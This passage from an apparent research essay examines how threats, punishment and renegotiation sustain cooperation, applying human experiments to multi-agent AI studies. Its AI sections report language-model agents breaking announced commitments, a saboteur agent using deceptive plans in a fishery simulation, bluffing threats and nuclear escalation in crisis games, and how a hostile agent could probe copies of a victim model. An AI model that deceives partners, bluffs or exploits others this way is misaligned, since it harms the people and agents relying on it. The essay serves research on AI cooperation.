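An exact threshold tells a prober how much it can take. If a victim announces that it will punish any total above 50, a prober that believes this takes 50 and stops. Suppose instead that the threshold is hidden, as in the first example, and that a punished prober forfeits everything it has taken and pays a further 40. If it aims for a total of t, its expected gain is

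t(1 − t/100) − 40t/100.

The prober's expected gain is highest at t = 30, where it is 9. Hiding the threshold has reduced the prober's maximum take from 50 to 30 and its expected gain from 50 to 9.

Announcing a threshold of 10 would achieve the same thing only if a partner believed that the victim would punish a loss of 11. The partner has no reason to believe this if punishing would do the victim more harm than it would prevent. A vague threshold can protect against offences that the victim would not punish, because the prober can't be sure which those are. Pannell observes in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* that uncertainty about a sharp threshold makes the decision rather like one with a smooth transition. In the example, each step raises the overall risk by one percentage point, and a prober that has more to lose stops sooner.

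Vagueness also has drawbacks, however. The prober in this example is punished 30 per cent of the time, while the one that faced an exact threshold of 50 never was. Honest partners also suffer, because they can't tell how much carelessness the victim will forgive. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, note that in earlier experiments people managed shared resources better when they knew the critical thresholds. The comparison is imperfect, because a victim may decide to let an offence go, whereas a fish stock collapses without anyone deciding that it should.

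A victim that is reluctant to respond gains the most from an exact rule, because a vague one gives it an excuse not to respond each time. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes a hypothetical case in which the Soviet Union takes Berlin through small moves, each with an innocent explanation. At every stage the defenders ask whether the latest move counts as an invasion, and they lose the city before they have an answer. An exact rule settles that question in advance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) proposes that states use laws and automated algorithms to commit themselves to responses they might later prefer to avoid, and cites the American system of military alert levels as a precedent.

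Threats seem to work best when the definition of a violation is exact but the timing of the punishment is uncertain. If the victim keeps an exact total of violations but responds at an unpredictable point, the situation resembles the last row of the earlier table, where a gradual prober has almost no chance of succeeding. But the victim will sometimes punish a partner whose few small offences were all accidents.

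### What may differ for AI agents

No published experiment seems to have let one AI agent probe how much another will tolerate, so most of what follows is inference. The pricing experiments described earlier suggest that agents differ in how they respond to small violations. Small price cuts were profitable against Tran and Yu's retaliating models, but Calvano and colleagues' programs responded to small cuts about as strongly as to large ones.

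There is little evidence that language models use salami tactics unprompted. In the games run by Shi and colleagues, the rate at which agents broke their announcements mostly fell or stayed level over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 was one exception. In a game where somebody has to volunteer, its rate rose from 10 per cent in the first round to 38 per cent in the sixth. These rates measure how often agents broke their announcements, not by how much, so they would not show whether an agent broke its word by a little more each time.

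A government can test a border only a few times a year, and each test may start a crisis. A hostile agent could make thousands of small trials with almost no effort, share what it learned with other programs, and spread its trials across many partners. People seem to guard against changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. Most of the language models cooperated about as often or more often with shuffled partners. A succession of strangers didn't make those models warier, though they might still respond to a violation.

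Victims lose more when they are identical copies. Suppose 100 copies of an agent share one hidden threshold, again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A prober can increase the amount it takes from one copy in steps of 1 until that copy punishes it. It then knows the threshold almost exactly and can take just under that amount from each of the other 99, nearly 50 per copy on average. If each copy had its own threshold, the prober would risk punishment from every copy, and with the penalties used above it could expect only 9 from each.

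Software can also make salami tactics harder. A person forgets small grievances, but a program can keep an exact record of them for years, and copies with the same owner could share that record. Che and colleagues' model suggests that such copies have an unusually strong reason to act together. The more closely the attacker's gains from two victims are correlated, the more likely it is that an attacker of one will also attack the other, and for copies the correlation is usually high. A copy that learns of an attack on another copy can therefore treat it as a warning about itself, but a copy that handles each conversation separately will not learn of the attack unless its owner tells it.

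## Does cooperation unravel once free riding goes unpunished?

An unpunished violation can do more harm than the loss it causes directly. Members that cooperated only out of fear learn that they had nothing to fear. Other members were never afraid, but they contribute about as much as they see others contribute, so they cut back when someone stops. Economists call such agents *conditional cooperators*.

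### One free rider among ten

Suppose ten agents play a public goods game and each contributes 20 tokens, until one of them stops contributing for good. The other nine are conditional cooperators. In every round, each of them gives the average of what the nine other members gave in the round before. For any one cooperator, those nine are the free rider and eight fellow cooperators. If the cooperators each gave c tokens last time, the average is 8c/9, so their contributions shrink by a factor of 8/9 a round:

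20 → 17.8 → 15.8 → 14.0 → …

After ten rounds each of the nine cooperators gives 20 × (8/9)¹⁰, or about 6 tokens. Each has only declined to give more than the others' average, without trying to exploit anyone.

Contributions decline much faster in a small group. With three conditional cooperators and one free rider, the factor is 2/3, and contributions fall to about 0.3 tokens after ten rounds. In a group of 100, they would still be about 18. A single lapse does limited damage. If the tenth agent withholds its tokens once and then goes back to matching the others, contributions settle at 18 each and don't return to 20, because no agent gives more than the average it sees.

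The prospect of this decline can deter free riding. Suppose, as in the game described earlier, that each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, which the group shares equally. Full cooperation then gives every member 32 a round. In a group of four, a permanent free rider gets 44 in the first round, then 36, then about 31, falling towards 20. With δ = 0.9, free riding is worth 260 in total, less than the 320 from cooperating. In a group of ten, however, the others withdraw so slowly that free riding is worth 344. The latent threat of withdrawal therefore deters free riding only in small groups.

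### People match one another only in part

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) measured how closely people follow this rule. In the experiment, 140 students in Zurich filled in a table stating how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Any row could determine real payments, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Of the students, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent would never contribute anything. Another 12 per cent gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less, and 10 per cent fitted no clear pattern.

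The same students also played ten rounds in which nobody could punish. The researchers reshuffled the groups of four after every round. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to find out why. When every simulated player matched its expectation of the others exactly, contributions stayed where they began. When the players followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. They also fell when the researchers removed the free riders and gave every player the same average rule:

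contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (others' average contribution).

If a group started at 20 tokens and everyone applied this rule to the previous round, contributions would drop to 9.5, then 5.0, then 3.1, and eventually settle near 1.7. The real decline was slower because the students revised their expectations gradually, giving somewhat more weight to their earlier beliefs than to what they had just seen.

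The average person's rule is enough to make cooperation decline even without free riders, who only speed up the decline. The ten-agent example therefore understates the decline to expect among people, since its cooperators match the average in full. If cooperation declines after an unpunished violation, the violation may not be the main cause.

The decline is not necessarily permanent. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an earlier experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed when the game restarted. This makes sense if people had been responding to disappointing partners and were willing to try again, but it would be odd if they had simply learned that free riding earns more money.

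### Adding and removing the threat

Conditional cooperators can single out a free rider only by punishing it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave 112 students that option for ten rounds and withheld it for another ten, varying the order between sessions. The groups of four and the payoffs were the same as in the Zurich experiment. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The punisher gave up one token to assign one point and 30 to assign ten. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members every round.

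| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

People punished each other, which purely selfish players would not have done, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two thirds of the round's earnings.

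We learn the most about latent threats from the rounds in which the rules changed. Six fixed groups first played ten rounds without punishment. When punishment became possible in round 11, all six contributed more than they had in round 1, even though they chose their contributions before anyone had been punished. Given Andreoni's result, a fresh start might explain some of the increase, but it would not obviously lift contributions above their original level. The possibility of punishment seems to explain the rest. An untested threat can therefore raise cooperation among people, at least for a round.

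Four other fixed groups could punish free riders for ten rounds and then lost the option. Their successful cooperation in those rounds did not create a habit that lasted without the threat. They contributed an average of 18.1 tokens in the last round with punishment. Contributions dropped immediately when the option was removed, averaging 7.4 tokens over the next ten rounds and 3.6 in the last of those.

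This is strong evidence that punishment mattered, but it may exaggerate the effect of a single unpunished violation. Fehr and Gächter announced the change, so everyone knew at once that free riding had become safe. When a violation goes unanswered, witnesses may think the victim didn't notice it or will respond later. They should then lose confidence more slowly, and perhaps regain it more easily.

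People will also choose to live under the threat of punishment once they have seen its effects. In an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, players could join a group where members could pay to punish free riders or a group where they couldn't. Before each round, they saw what each group was earning. Minkel reports in *The Lure of Punishment* that most players began in the group without punishment, and almost all moved to the other as its earnings grew. Their initial choice suggests that people don't always foresee how sanctions can benefit them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a similar choice, but the models that joined the sanctioning group almost never punished.

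### A threat that went quiet after people had used it

Ten rounds are too few to show whether a threat can keep working once people rarely carry it out, so Gächter, Renner and Sefton ran a longer game in 2008. As Yong (2008) describes in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, they put 207 people into groups of three that stayed together for either ten or fifty rounds, and the players knew in advance which it would be. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token invested in the common project paid half a token to each of the three members. In some groups, players could also give up one token to take three from somebody else.

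The option to punish raised contributions by about 3.6 tokens in the ten-round game and by 9.6 in the fifty-round game. In the short game, players who could punish earned 4.7 fewer tokens a round than players who couldn't, because the punishments destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. In the long game, they earned about 3 more.

These figures give a rough idea of how much less people punished in the long game. If everybody contributes one more token, each player earns half a token more. The extra 9.6 tokens in the long game should have added 4.8 to each player's earnings, but the gain was about 3. If both figures are averages over the whole game, punishing and being punished together reduced each player's earnings by about 1.8 tokens per round. The same calculation for the short game gives about 6.5. Since the average for the long game includes its early rounds, the losses late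 in the game were probably smaller still. The researchers, quoted in the magazine Reason, concluded that the costs of punishment "become negligible" in the long run.

Gächter's explanation comes close to the definition of a latent threat. According to Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, he said that in the long run "punishment just works as a threat" and is very rarely needed, because free riders now knew there were punishers in the group. They had learned this from the punishment in the early rounds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a threat can keep working after people have largely stopped carrying it out, but much weaker evidence about a threat that nobody has ever carried out.

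AI agents that learned to cooperate through many rounds of cheating and retaliation might resemble these groups, provided that they still meet the same partners. Agents that have just met, or that have never seen a violation punished, have not been through the early rounds that the groups' later cooperation depended on.

Fear of punishment may not have been the only reason for cooperation in the later rounds. Once everyone contributes a lot, conditional cooperators have reason to continue whether or not anyone would punish them. However, contributions in Fehr and Gächter's four groups fell as soon as the threat was gone, which suggests that this reason is not enough by itself. Forty rounds with little or no punishment might build more trust than ten, but the 2008 experiment did not test this by removing the option to punish.

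Average earnings fell sharply in the last of the fifty rounds, which Yong attributes to people free riding or punishing with impunity. To the extent that punishment caused the fall, players had remained willing to punish even when it could no longer improve anyone's behaviour. To the extent that free riding caused it, some had cooperated only while they expected later rounds. It would be useful to know both things about a group of AI agents before one of them has a reason to leave.

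The long-run gain in earnings may also depend on punishment being so simple in this game. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when members have more kinds of punishment to choose from. Retaliation against the punisher is an obvious kind to add.

### When nobody sees whether the threat is real

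*Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2008) came closer to isolating a latent threat. In the experiment, players could pay to punish one another, but nobody learned of any punishment until the session had ended. Players still punished free riders, even though this could not change how anyone played, and they continued to cooperate.

During the session, these players had no evidence about whether free riding was being punished, so the threat rested only on their expectations. Those expectations were correct, but if everyone had secretly decided not to punish, the players would have seen the same things and presumably behaved the same way. The session reproduced with people the situation that the theory of self-confirming equilibrium describes. It shows that an unverified belief in punishment can sustain cooperation for the length of a laboratory session.

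People come to such an experiment with a lifetime's experience of how others react to cheats, but a newly trained agent has such experience only if its training provides it. An agent built on a language model may have been trained on text about punishment, but the evidence discussed earlier gives little reason to assume that this makes it expect its partners to punish.

Beliefs are also less durable when people can see that warnings have no consequences. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) had 224 students play 40 rounds in groups of four. In some groups, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In others, they could send up to ten points of disapproval, which had no effect on earnings. Contributions rose throughout the game in groups that could reduce earnings. In groups that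 could only express disapproval, contributions rose until the seventh round, then declined to a level no higher than in groups that could do neither.

Sparks and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people learn to ignore signals without consequences, much as predators get used to the false eyes on some animals' bodies. Bluffing agents face the same danger. Their objections may restrain others at first, but each one that leads to nothing gives the others more reason to ignore the next.

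### One bad agent in a shared fishery

The clearest attempts to observe AI agents depleting a shared resource use GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In one scenario, language-model agents share a fishing lake, decide each month how much to catch, and then discuss the results. If they take too much, the fish die out and everyone's income ends, so even a selfish agent has reason to hold back if it cares about its long-term catch.

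Groups of agents often destroyed the resource even without a saboteur. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that only a small fraction of the original models kept the resource going, and that most failures occurred because agents could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one remedy, a sentence in the prompt that tells each agent how much everyone could take before the stock begins to shrink. A fishery can therefore collapse through poor planning alone, without any free riding or failure of deterrence.

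In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four agents uncooperative and ran the game for up to twelve months. Another language model wrote this agent a plan in one of six styles, including open greed, deception and panic buying, and revised it after every month. The table compares groups with and without such an agent, averaged over the six styles.

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Runs lasting 12 months, all cooperative | Runs lasting 12 months, one uncooperative |
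|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise this as a contrast between perfect stability and rapid collapse. That is accurate for the two GPT models, but the other four struggled to sustain the fishery even when every agent was meant to cooperate. Mistral 7B failed in the first month in both conditions.

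The saboteur could have emptied the lake even if the other three agents kept cooperating, so the collapses don't show that cooperation unravelled, with the others giving up once they saw someone cheat. In a sample plan for the greedy style, the saboteur takes 25 units a month, while agents in the successful cooperative groups averaged 10. Suppose that the lake holds at most 100 units and that whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Four agents that take 10 each can fish forever. If one takes 25 and the others stay at 10, the stock falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake.

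The study's measure of overuse can't show whether cooperation unravels either. It counts how often an agent takes more than a sustainable amount, which falls as the stock shrinks. In the example, a catch of 10 is sustainable in the first two months but excessive in the third, so the measure would count agents that kept cooperating as overusing the lake. To detect unravelling, researchers would need to compare the three agents' catches with what they would have taken from an equally depleted lake if nobody had cheated.

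These results do show that the other agents failed to stop the saboteur in time. They had few ways to do so, since the game only let them argue or change their own catches. Catching less would have left more fish for the saboteur, and catching more would have emptied the lake sooner.

One of the six styles was itself a threat to punish. In the sample plan, the agent warns the others that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later month. This is a grim trigger strategy whose punishment would harm everyone who depends on the fishery. An agent that took 10 units, the average in the successful groups, would have set it off. Of the six styles, groups with a punishing agent survived longest, because that agent cooperated until someone exceeded its limit. Even so, a threat like this can endanger a common resource when the punisher has no way to hurt only the offender.

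Newer work has not closed these gaps. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with three or five agents, but every group consists of copies of one model, and the four models tested date from 2024 and 2025. That design suits a study of how relationships between agents affect their decisions, but it does not show how a group of current leading models would react to a stranger that overfishes.

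### When contributions should hold up

Cooperation unravels only if members respond to one another. If nine agents each give 20 tokens regardless of what the others do, a free rider reduces the total by 20 but doesn't change what the others give. The small language models in Teo's experiment, whose contributions did not decline over ten rounds, may have behaved more like these agents than like people. Agents that never learn what the others gave also can't reduce their own contributions in response.

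A few unconditional contributors can also stop the decline in a group made up mostly of conditional cooperators. If one of the ten agents always gives nothing, one always gives 20 tokens, and the other eight match the average of everyone else, the eight will settle at 10 tokens rather than zero. With two unconditional contributors and one free rider, the remaining seven will settle at about 13. In general, exact matchers end up at the average contribution of the members that never adjust. This suggests that reliably cooperative agents could be useful in a mixed group, although people match imperfectly, which would lower contributions.

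Some agents may cooperate by disposition. Claude Opus 4.6 may be one, since it often cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, but it nearly always stopped cooperating after a defection. If a group of ten such agents all defected after one member did, their cooperation would collapse in a single round, much faster than in the example with gradual matching. It therefore matters how these models respond when only one of several partners cheats, which is still unknown.

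Among people, cooperation sometimes holds up better without punishment than the standard experiments suggest. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could sustain high cooperation over many rounds without punishment. In Sparks and colleagues' simplest control groups, contributions fell at first, as usual, but surprisingly recovered about halfway through the 40 rounds before falling again. A developer could give agents a similar appeal in their instructions, but it would reach only the agents that the developer controls, and a hostile partner would have no reason to heed it.

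## What happens when the threat is finally tested?

The victim of a deliberate violation can let it pass or retaliate. If the victim retaliates, the violator can accept the loss and go back to cooperating, or it can strike back. The table shows each side's total discounted payoff, from the round of the violation onwards, for several possible sequels in the running prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. If nobody had cheated, each side would have received 30.

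| What follows the violation | Violator | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim keeps cooperating and the violator keeps cheating | 50 | 0 |
| The victim keeps cooperating and the violator stops after one round | 32 | 27 |
| Both defect for three rounds, then cooperate again | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| The violator cooperates for two rounds while the victim defects, then both cooperate | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| The two take turns retaliating for ever | 26.3 | 23.7 |
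| Both defect for ever | 14 | 9 |

Every kind of retaliation in the table leaves the violator with less than 30, so each would have deterred a violator that foresaw it. But the victim chooses after the threat has already failed, so it has to consider what it would gain by punishing now. The violator's next move depends on whether it can still get cooperation back and whether enough rounds remain to make that worthwhile.

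The choice also affects what onlookers believe. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that an agent is a punisher, and that punishers respond to four violations in five. They then see a 64 per cent chance that the next violation will be punished. If the agent lets one pass, this falls to 36 per cent, but if it punishes, it rises only to 80 per cent. An agent that others already believe therefore loses more credibility by letting a violation pass than it gains by punishing one. The opposite is true of an agent that others think has only a 20 per cent chance of being a punisher. One punishment raises the expected risk from 16 to 80 per cent, while one lapse lowers it only to about 4 per cent.

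### The temptation to forgive

Grim trigger's weakness is that both players would gain by renegotiating after a violation. Each gets 10 under the punishment and would get 30 if they resumed cooperating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that the chance to renegotiate can make a threat implausible whenever punishing one player also hurts the other. A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out that, in the usual theory, punishing a violator is rational for the victim only if the violator would punish the victim for not doing so. A violator that wants to be forgiven has little reason to do that.

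How much this weakens the threat depends on how soon the two resume cooperating. A partner that cheats once gets 32 if they resume immediately, compared with 30 if it never cheats. If they resume after one round of mutual defection, it still gets 30.2. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if the punishment lasts at least two rounds, and a two-round punishment lowers the payoff to 28.6.

The threat can still deter cheating when there is some doubt that it will be carried out. Suppose the violator immediately proposes a fresh start, and the victim either agrees or punishes for ever. The violator gains from cheating only if the chance of agreement is above 89 per cent. The threshold is the same for a partner that plans to cheat again each time the victim forgives it. Grim trigger is so harsh that even a small risk that the victim will refuse a fresh start deters cheating.

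A pricing program with a fixed policy can't respond to an offer to resume cooperation, so renegotiation doesn't weaken any punishment the policy contains. But agents built on language models can read such an offer and may be persuaded by it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses prisoner's dilemmas to study when these agents apologise, whether they cooperate afterwards and how their opponents respond. Each scenario is independent of the others, though, so the experiment can't show whether a victim learns to distrust a partner that apologises and then cheats again.

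### Punishments that the victim wants to carry out

A punishment is safer from renegotiation if the victim would lose by dropping it. In the fourth row of the table, the violator does penance by cooperating for two rounds while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the violator defects during the penance, the two rounds start over.

After a violation, the victim can expect 5 in each of the next two rounds and 3 a round after that, worth 33.8 in total. Forgiving at once would give it only 30, so it has no reason to do that. The violator can expect 24.3 if it accepts the penance but only 22.9 if it holds out for one round first, so it does better to accept immediately. This penance deters about as well as three rounds of mutual defection and leaves the victim much better off.

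Farrell and Maskin's condition, weak renegotiation-proofness, captures the difference. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the play it prescribes after one history never leaves both players worse off than the play it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails because both players prefer its cooperative phase to its punishment phase. The penance rule passes because the victim prefers the penance to cooperation. Two players who always defect also pass, so the condition rules out implausible threats but doesn't guarantee cooperation.

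Farrell and Maskin found that in many games, requiring threats to meet this condition strictly limits the cooperative outcomes that players can sustain. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in nearly all finite two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one equilibrium that meets the condition and wastes nothing. Both findings can hold because some ways of sharing the gains may remain possible when others don't. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* reports that Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found a gap in part of Farrell and Maskin's proof for one class of games. The penance example doesn't depend on that proof, because the payoffs above are enough to verify it.

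A group can also protect a harsher punishment by treating a proposal to drop it as a further offence. If the player that proposes peace does worse and the player that refuses does better, neither will want to propose peace. None of these conditions is settled, since *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes treating renegotiation satisfactorily as a longstanding challenge.

Penance has two practical weaknesses. If the agents disagree about which of them cheated, each will wait for the other to make amends. The victim may also profit from the offence. In the table it ends up with 30.4, slightly more than if nobody had cheated, so it has a reason to provoke or invent violations. A single round of penance would remove this temptation by leaving the victim with 28.8, but the violator would then get 29.3 and lose almost nothing by cheating.

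### A forced betrayal followed by amends

The forced betrayal in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* resembles this pattern. Two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro chose how much to sell each round, and the price fell as their total sales rose. By the fifth round, both had settled on 3.75 units, which maximised their joint profit and earned each about 28.1. The researchers then made one agent sell 5.625, the most profitable amount for a single round if its partner stayed at 3.75. The partner raised its own sales to 5. When the researchers next made the first agent sell only 2.5, the partner returned to 3.75.

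Under the payoff formula, the cheat would have earned 31.6 if its partner had stayed at 3.75, but the retaliation reduced this to 24.6. During the round of amends, the cheat earned 21.9 and its victim earned 32.8, so the victim had good reason to accept the amends, as the theory of renegotiation requires.

Most of the retaliation was probably self-protection. Once the cheat was selling 5.625, the victim would have earned the most in that round by selling about 4.69. Only the last quarter of its increase, from 4.69 to 5, counts as punishment by the standard that Tran and Yu applied to pricing programs. Those extra sales lowered the victim's profit by only about 0.1, so the test doesn't show that the agent would accept a serious loss to punish a cheat.

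It also doesn't show whether amends were necessary, because the researchers illustrate a single sequence, with no comparison in which the cheat simply went back to 3.75. They controlled the cheat throughout, so it never had to decide whether to make amends. The timing of the retaliation is unclear too, because the paper puts it in the same round as the betrayal even though the agents moved simultaneously.

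The agents may also have retaliated because they were instructed to. The paper's sample prompt for cooperative play, written for a different game, includes an instruction to punish an opponent that exploits the agent. If the sellers had a similar prompt, the experiment shows that a developer can get a model to retaliate by instructing it to, but not that the model would retaliate without the instruction. In the final round, the agents chose the most profitable response, so they would not have deliberately punished a partner that cheated then.

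### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have responded very differently to threats in a more hostile setting. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders declared an intention and chose an action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the declared intention, and neither leader saw the other's choice until both had moved.

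Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, the mildest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. An appendix gives a different figure for this higher level, 4 of 28 cases, or 14 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Five of 28 would round to 18 per cent, so the counts may differ by a single case, but both counts are too small to support fine distinctions.

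Payne reports that the few successes involved leaders that had already shown they would follow through. This fits the earlier example, in which one punishment greatly raised the credibility of an agent that others doubted. Payne's count of 285 explicit conditional threats supports this pattern less well. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually acted more in line with its warnings. Yet their immediate success rates were almost the same, at 27 and 29 per cent. In their written assessments, though, opponents came to treat Claude's threats as more credible.

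A reputation for bluffing could also mislead opponents. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, an agent that has let earlier violations pass may respond differently when it is about to lose everything.

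The game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A leader that backed down therefore usually lost territory. In some scenarios, leaders were also told that any sign of weakness would drive allies away. No leader chose any of the eight concessions on offer. This might reflect the models' dispositions, but it could equally be a sensible response to these rules.

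Counting de-escalation also sets a higher standard than deterrence requires. If an opponent would have launched a strike but holds its position because of a threat, the threat has worked, yet Payne counts this as a failure. The paper also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military actions, so there is no baseline for the 25 per cent figure. The leaders were in conflict from the start, so their threats were rarely punishments for breaking established cooperation. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and developers have since released newer models.

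### The same models without an opponent

Models seem much more restrained when they only give advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in each of many written scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

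In Payne's simulation, by contrast, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Part of the gap arises because each game gives the players many chances to use them. The two players together made an average of about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent risk of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. An opponent that escalates and a scoring rule that rewards going further probably explain some of the rest, although the two studies also used mostly different models.

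The benchmark can't show whether a model would carry out a threat, because each question ends with one answer and nobody responds. Threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them were alternative options, so the low rate of use does not mean that the threats were bluffs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A partner that tests a threat once may therefore not learn how the model will respond the next time.

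### When the violator strikes back

In the outcomes so far, a violator eventually accepts its punishment. In standard public goods experiments with people, a free rider who is punished can't retaliate within the same round. Nikos Nikiforakis changed this in an experiment published in 2008, letting players pay to punish whoever had just punished them. People became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down.

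In the public goods game described earlier, the other players spent only 4 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain of 12. If the free rider then spends 4 tokens to retaliate at the same rate, the punishers lose another 12. Punishing has reduced their earnings by 16 tokens instead of 4, so each of them has a stronger reason to leave the punishing to the others.

The free rider's ability to retaliate is also a latent threat. If it deters the others from punishing, the free rider never has to retaliate. An observer would see only unpunished free riding, and might wrongly conclude that the members had never been willing to punish it.

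A feud can also start because each side sees the other's retaliation as a new offence. This is how tit for tat produces the endless retaliation in the fifth row of the table. Neither side has to be malicious; the violator only has to treat the victim's response to its cheating as if the victim had cheated first. An agent can avoid this if it remembers why its partner is defecting, which it can't do if it sees only the latest move.

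It is uncertain whether language models would strike back in this way. Payne's leaders often answered escalation with escalation, but the scoring gave them reason to. Teo's small models showed no sign of revenge, though their prompts never identified who had punished them. In a useful test, a violator would know that it had lost tokens because it cheated, and it could spend tokens to retaliate. Researchers would compare its response with that of an agent that lost the same amount for no reason.

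### Copies that respond together

When several victims run on the same model, they may all make the same decision. Suppose a free rider faces three other players in the public goods game, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of spending 4 tokens on punishment. At least one will punish 87.5 per cent of the time. If the three are copies that always decide alike, half the time nobody punishes, and half the time all three do. Together they then remove 36 tokens, three times the free rider's gain, and leave it with 8. That is far more than is needed to deter it, and the excess may give it a reason to retaliate or leave.

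*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) offers some evidence about copies acting together. Each game used two or three copies of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet or Gemini. In every round, each copy chose to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not punish the attacker, and the only deterrent was the loss of further peaceful rounds.

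In the two-player games, the copies did not know how many rounds there would be. Of these 80 games, 52 ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first round. With three players, 65 of 80 games ended in an attack, and in 33 of them all three copies attacked at once. If every copy had attacked independently at the overall rate of about 62 per cent, we would expect this in only about 19 games. But some models attacked much more readily than others, so combining their results would produce more unanimous attacks than that even if the copies within each game decided independently.

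The prospect of future rounds still mattered to some models. Copies of Sonnet never attacked each other in two-player games of unknown length, but all 20 of their games ended in an attack when they knew there would be exactly ten rounds. They faced no punishment for attacking in either case, so the prospect of further cooperation seems to have restrained them as long as they couldn't tell when it would end.

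Messages between the copies reduced the number of games that ended in an attack from 52 to 34. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who wanted to attack announce it a round in advance, to remove the fear of a surprise. Such messages helped prevent a first violation, but Chupilkin could not test whether they would help repair the damage afterwards, because the first attack ended the game.

The experiment also doesn't show whether copies would punish in unison, since most of them attacked before anyone had cheated. Even if copies read the same report of a violation under the same instructions, they have no obvious way to decide which of them should respond. A violator could also test apologies on one copy and send the one that worked to the rest. Jensen and colleagues found variation between identical runs, which suggests that only some copies would accept the apology.

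## Does deterring grave violations invite minor ones?

A victim that can retaliate only by badly harming itself has little reason to retaliate over a small loss. Scholars of nuclear strategy developed this observation into the stability–instability paradox, which in its classic form holds that two nuclear powers become more willing to fight each other with conventional weapons as they feel safer from nuclear war.

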